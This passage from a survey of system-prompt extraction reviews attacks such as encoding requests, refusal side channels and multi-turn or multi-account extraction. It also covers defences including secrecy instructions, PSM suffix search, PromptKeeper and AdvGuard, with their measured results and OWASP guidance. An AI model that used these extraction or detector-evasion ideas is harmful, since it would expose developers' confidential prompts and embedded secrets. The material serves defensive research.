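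The reply also has limits, because the improved white-box attacks mostly had to make the model produce one short, known phrase such as "Hacked", which suits a search that needs a target text. An agent can carry out a harmful action after many different answers, and nobody has yet shown that the better algorithms keep their advantage in such cases. There is even less evidence for extraction. The tests of LeakAgent and JustAsk included only one gradient search, PLeak, which had to rely on transfer when the target was closed. The study of the three fixed queries also lists a version of GCG adapted for extraction, but the figures for that version come from the older models that Hui and colleagues attacked.

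## 2023 to 2026: attempts to keep system prompts confidential

Many developers treat their system prompts as property. More than half of the applications that Hui and colleagues counted on Poe kept theirs confidential. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, agree with Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito that the prompt is often what sets a product apart. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, note that people now trade good prompts on online marketplaces, which gives attackers a reason to persist. Another reason for confidentiality is that a leaked prompt can help an attacker plan an injection, as in the Windsurf case.

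Others think that hiding prompts is a waste of effort. In April 2023 Willison advised developers to treat their prompts as public, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito came to a similar conclusion. Their position follows from the fact that any instruction that changes a model's answers leaves some information in them. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say that only withholding the prompt from the model would make it perfectly private.

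The disagreement is therefore about whether partial protection is worthwhile, which depends on what the prompt contains. If a rival needs a week instead of a minute to copy the bicycle shop's assistant, he may not bother. Partial protection is less useful for the discount code PEDAL20, because one customer who extracts it can post it online for everybody.

### Telling the model to keep the prompt secret

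The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. How well this works depends on the model and the attack, as the tests of the three fixed queries and of JustAsk showed. Jiang and colleagues tried such a sentence on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B against 16 extraction queries from earlier research, and it worked in 18% of cases. It never worked against output2prompt, which infers the prompt from ordinary answers.

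Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested whether models that refuse direct requests for their system prompts would reveal them when asked in other ways. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details, such as access keys, and kept the 46 that the models consistently protected when asked directly. They then requested these prompts in 13 altered forms and used a judge model to decide whether anything had leaked. With the most effective form for each of the seven models, between 59% and 96% of the prompts leaked at least in part. The researchers think the models treated these requests as harmless formatting tasks. A developer who has only seen the assistant refuse direct requests therefore knows little about how safe the prompt is.

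Sahu and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a reasoning model rewrote each system prompt once, before deployment. It turned a brief request for secrecy into explicit rules that also cover partial and indirect disclosure and override any user request. Afterwards, the most effective form of request still extracted between 13% and 65% of the prompts, depending on the model. The rate fell from 63% to 13% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 89% to 65% on LLaMA-3-8B. The rewriting adds almost nothing to the running cost. However, the researchers did not measure how well the assistants still did their jobs, and they used the same requests before and after the rewriting, so an attacker who knew the new rules might do better.

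### Searching for better protective text

Jawad and Brunel's method, PSM (Prompt Sensitivity Minimization), uses a program to search for a short protective suffix to add to the system prompt. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so developers can use it with closed models.

The program tries each suffix against 50 extraction requests. For each request a, it computes Rₐ, the share of the system prompt's tokens that appear in the answer in the same order. It combines the results into one leakage score:

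L(S) = (1/10) × log Σₐ exp(10 × Rₐ)

The exponential gives most weight to the requests that extract the most, because an attacker needs only one that works. The score ranges from 0.39, when no request recovers anything, to 1.39, when all 50 recover everything. The search can stop when the score falls below 0.65. At that threshold, every request could still recover 26% of the prompt, or one could recover 64% if the other 49 recover nothing.

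A suffix that made the assistant refuse every question would leak nothing, so the program also measures usefulness, U. GPT-4o writes model answers to ordinary questions, and U compares how close the assistant comes to them with and without the suffix. The program looks for the suffix with the lowest value of:

L(S) + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

If a suffix lowers U to 0.88, the penalty is 2, which is more than the worst possible leakage score, so the program will rank almost any suffix that keeps the assistant useful above it. GPT-4o-mini writes five suffixes at a time. It is then given the ten best so far, with their scores, to improve on, for up to ten rounds.

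The table shows results for 30 application-style system prompts. An extraction counted as successful if a judge model found a paraphrase of the prompt in the answer. The percentages are averages over 59 requests from the Raccoon catalogue, none of which the program had used in its search. In the columns marked "other language", the same requests also asked for the answer in another language.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, other language | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, other language |
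|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 35% | 59% | 59% |
| Sentence forbidding disclosure | 28% | – | 51% | – |
| Filter for five shared words in a row | 18% | 32% | 3% | 48% |
| PSM | 8% | 9% | 5% | 6% |

The filter worked well on GPT-4.1-mini except when the model answered in another language. Filters for verbatim text miss transformed text, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had already found, and the altered forms in the encoding study would get past them too. PSM was much more robust because it makes the model less likely to disclose the prompt in any form.

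Even so, the risk to a prompt can be higher than the 8% average for each request, because an attacker can send many requests. If the successes were spread evenly, an attacker who sent all 59 requests to GPT-5-mini would succeed between four and five times per prompt. The averages don't show whether the successes were instead concentrated on a few weak prompts.

PSM seems to affect ordinary users little. Usefulness stayed between 99.7% and 114.8% of its original level, but the highest figure casts doubt on the measure, which averages ratios that can become very large when the original answer scored close to zero. The developer has to pay for thousands of test queries before deployment. Jawad and Brunel did not test an attack designed against their suffixes, and they warn that protection may not extend to kinds of attack missing from the search. They leave attacks spread over a conversation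 to later work.

### A statistical test for leaks

Before the user sees the model's answer, PromptKeeper checks whether it looks like one that the model would have written without the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues chose this test over comparing the answer with the prompt because any measure of similarity misses some leaks.

The test uses M, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the system prompt p and the query q:

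M(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | p ⊕ q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

The service gets these probabilities at no extra cost while it generates the answer. Beforehand, the developer collects two sets of answers to real-world questions, one from the model with the system prompt and one from the model without it. This shows how M is distributed in each case. For a new answer, the service computes a ratio:

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

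Here g_with and g_without are the heights of the two distributions at M. If Λ is low, the answer resembles those from the model without the prompt, and the service sends it. Otherwise, the service treats the answer as a leak. The developer chooses α, the share of prompt-dependent answers that may pass by mistake, and the researchers usually set it to 5%.

In an invented example, M averages −0.6 for the bicycle shop's assistant with its prompt and −1.4 without it. In both cases, M follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. For α = 5%, the limit is −1.09. An answer with an M of −1.3 goes to the customer, while one with an M of −0.7 counts as a leak.

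Refusing to answer can also reveal information about the prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt limited drafts to 100 words. The attacker had the assistant repeat guesses at the limit. Wrong guesses came back unchanged, but guesses near 100 produced an empty answer, from which the attacker could infer that they were close. Instead of refusing, PromptKeeper therefore generates a new answer with a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. With this change, the assistant repeated both right and wrong guesses.

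In a test on 79 real prompts from the GPT Store, PromptKeeper lowered the average cosine similarity between Llama 3.1 8B's answers to extraction queries and the hidden prompt from 91.0 to 73.1 out of 100. The similarity was 73.2 when the model had no system prompt, so with PromptKeeper these queries gained the attacker practically nothing.

The defence was less complete against output2prompt. The token F1 score fell from 33.6 to 24.5 on Llama, compared with 22.0 without a system prompt. On Mistral it fell from 37.2 to 27.8, compared with 21.5. The defence removed about 78% of the attacker's advantage over the no-prompt baseline on Llama and 60% on Mistral.

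The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. When PromptKeeper replaces an answer, the user waits for a second one that doesn't follow the developer's instructions. The developer's examples of prompt-dependent answers are responses to real-world questions, not attacks. If customers ask similar questions, an α of 5% means by definition that about 95% of ordinary answers would fail the test. Yet Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated the answers as still following the system prompt well, and that a higher α improved the ratings. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the 95% figure unless the questions used for the developer's examples differ from those used for the ratings.

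PromptKeeper also needs the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which a developer who rents a closed model often can't get. All the attacks in the paper already existed, except for the demonstration with the word limit. An attacker who knew about the test might exploit its use of an average, because a single secret word in a long answer changes M very little.

### Detecting an attack over several messages

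A filter on incoming queries could stop an attack before the model writes anything. But a customer who asks what rules an assistant follows, and later asks for the exact wording of one of them, has sent two messages that look harmless separately. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, introduced AdvGuard, a detector that also examines how the messages in a session relate to one another. It has three stages:

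1. A small language model scores each message for signs of extraction and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard represents each remaining message as a vector and links it to the most similar earlier message, if the two are similar enough. Linked messages form groups, and a group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores.
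3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in these groups and decides whether they belong to an attack. If so, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Four messages joined by links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 have a group score of 2.4. The third stage has to distinguish an attacker who keeps rewording a request from a customer who keeps revising a letter, since both build up high scores.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on a mix of queries from four attack programs and nine times as many harmless ones. It caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. It improved most on older detectors against LeakAgent, whose attacking model is trained by reinforcement learning. PromptGuard caught about 35% of LeakAgent's queries and LLM Guard about 72%, while AdvGuard caught at least 94%. When the harmless messages came from real conversations,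 AdvGuard's first stage alone caught 69% of the attack queries, and the full system caught all of them. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

The researchers also ran PLeak and LeakAgent against several defences. The table shows how often the attacks recovered the whole system prompt, measured by substring match. Prompt obfuscation replaces the prompt with a hard-to-read equivalent, and often requires the model's weights.

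| Defence | PLeak, LLaMA 3.2 | PLeak, Qwen 2.5 | LeakAgent, LLaMA 3.2 | LeakAgent, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Instructions before and after the query | 61% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Filter that deletes prompt text | 14% | 29% | 12% | 33% |
| Prompt obfuscation | 2% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 2% | 1% | 9% |

AdvGuard did about as well as PromptKeeper without access to the system prompt or the answers. Its refusals therefore can't confirm a guess about the prompt in the way the email assistant's refusals did. PLeak worked when no defence was in place, which strengthens the suspicion that Nie and colleagues, who found it nearly useless on Llama 3.1, had not set it up well.

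Nayan and colleagues call these attacks adaptive because they can react to refusals, but neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. The comparison also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers submitted every candidate query from PLeak's search to the defended model. A real attacker would run the search on his own copy of an open model and send only the few finished queries.

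The second and third stages begin only once a group contains 30 messages. JustAsk's developers report that it needed an average of fewer than five turns on closed models, so only the first stage could have stopped it. An attacker could also divide the messages among several accounts, which AdvGuard does not connect. Nayan and colleagues reply that spreading out or rewording an attack takes more queries and makes it less efficient. That is probably true of a long search, but it matters little to an attacker who needs only a few messages.

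### From leaked prompts to hidden context

Official advice has moved towards assuming that prompts will leak. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, listed "System Prompt Leakage" seventh in its 2025 list for language-model applications. According to StackHawk's guide to that entry, *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM07*, the main danger is often what the leaked prompt contains, such as passwords, access keys or rules about who may do what, rather than the disclosure itself.

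OWASP (2026) dates its new edition 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the entry now ranks eighth under the name "Hidden Context Exposure" and covers any hidden operational context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also lists the new category. OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026) confirmed the updated rankings and wider coverage but did not list the ten entries, so the details of the change come from these secondary accounts.

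Hidden context includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. The training company SecureFlag says that exposing this context becomes a security problem when it reveals secrets or other details that substantially help an attacker, and advises developers to design applications as if outsiders could discover all of it. This advice doesn't settle the dispute over treating prompts as property, because a developer can follow it and still try to keep a prompt from competitors.

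### Developers who publish their prompts

Some companies have stopped keeping system prompts secret for at least some of their products. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since August 2024, so users can see how the instructions change. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change led the chatbot to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. The company said it hoped to strengthen trust in Grok by letting the public review changes to the prompts.

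These examples show that a product can succeed without a secret prompt, but both companies also make the underlying models, which competitors can't copy by reading a prompt. A small developer on Poe may have little besides the prompt to distinguish an application from its rivals. Publishing prompts also helps researchers, who can use the official text to check whether an extraction is genuine, as JustAsk did with Grok.

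### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Keeping passwords and discount codes out of the system prompt protects them more dependably than any of these defences. The bicycle shop can delete PEDAL20 from the prompt and have its checkout software apply the staff discount when a customer is logged in with a staff account, regardless of the assistant's output. No extraction attack can then recover the code from the assistant, because the model never receives it.

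The same principle applies to access decisions. If the assistant can look up orders, a system prompt might tell it to show customers only their own, but an injection could override that instruction. If the order database instead takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders, a hijacked assistant can't obtain anyone else's. The database access key belongs in the software that calls the database, where the model can't read it. In the 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, recommends more generally that developers assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

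Ordinary software can't do everything the prompt does. The assistant still needs instructions about tone, products and the shop's brand in its prompt, so a rival can still try to extract or imitate them. An attacker can also use an injection to misuse the assistant's legitimate access, for example by making it email a customer's order history to a stranger, unless the software restricts whom it can email.
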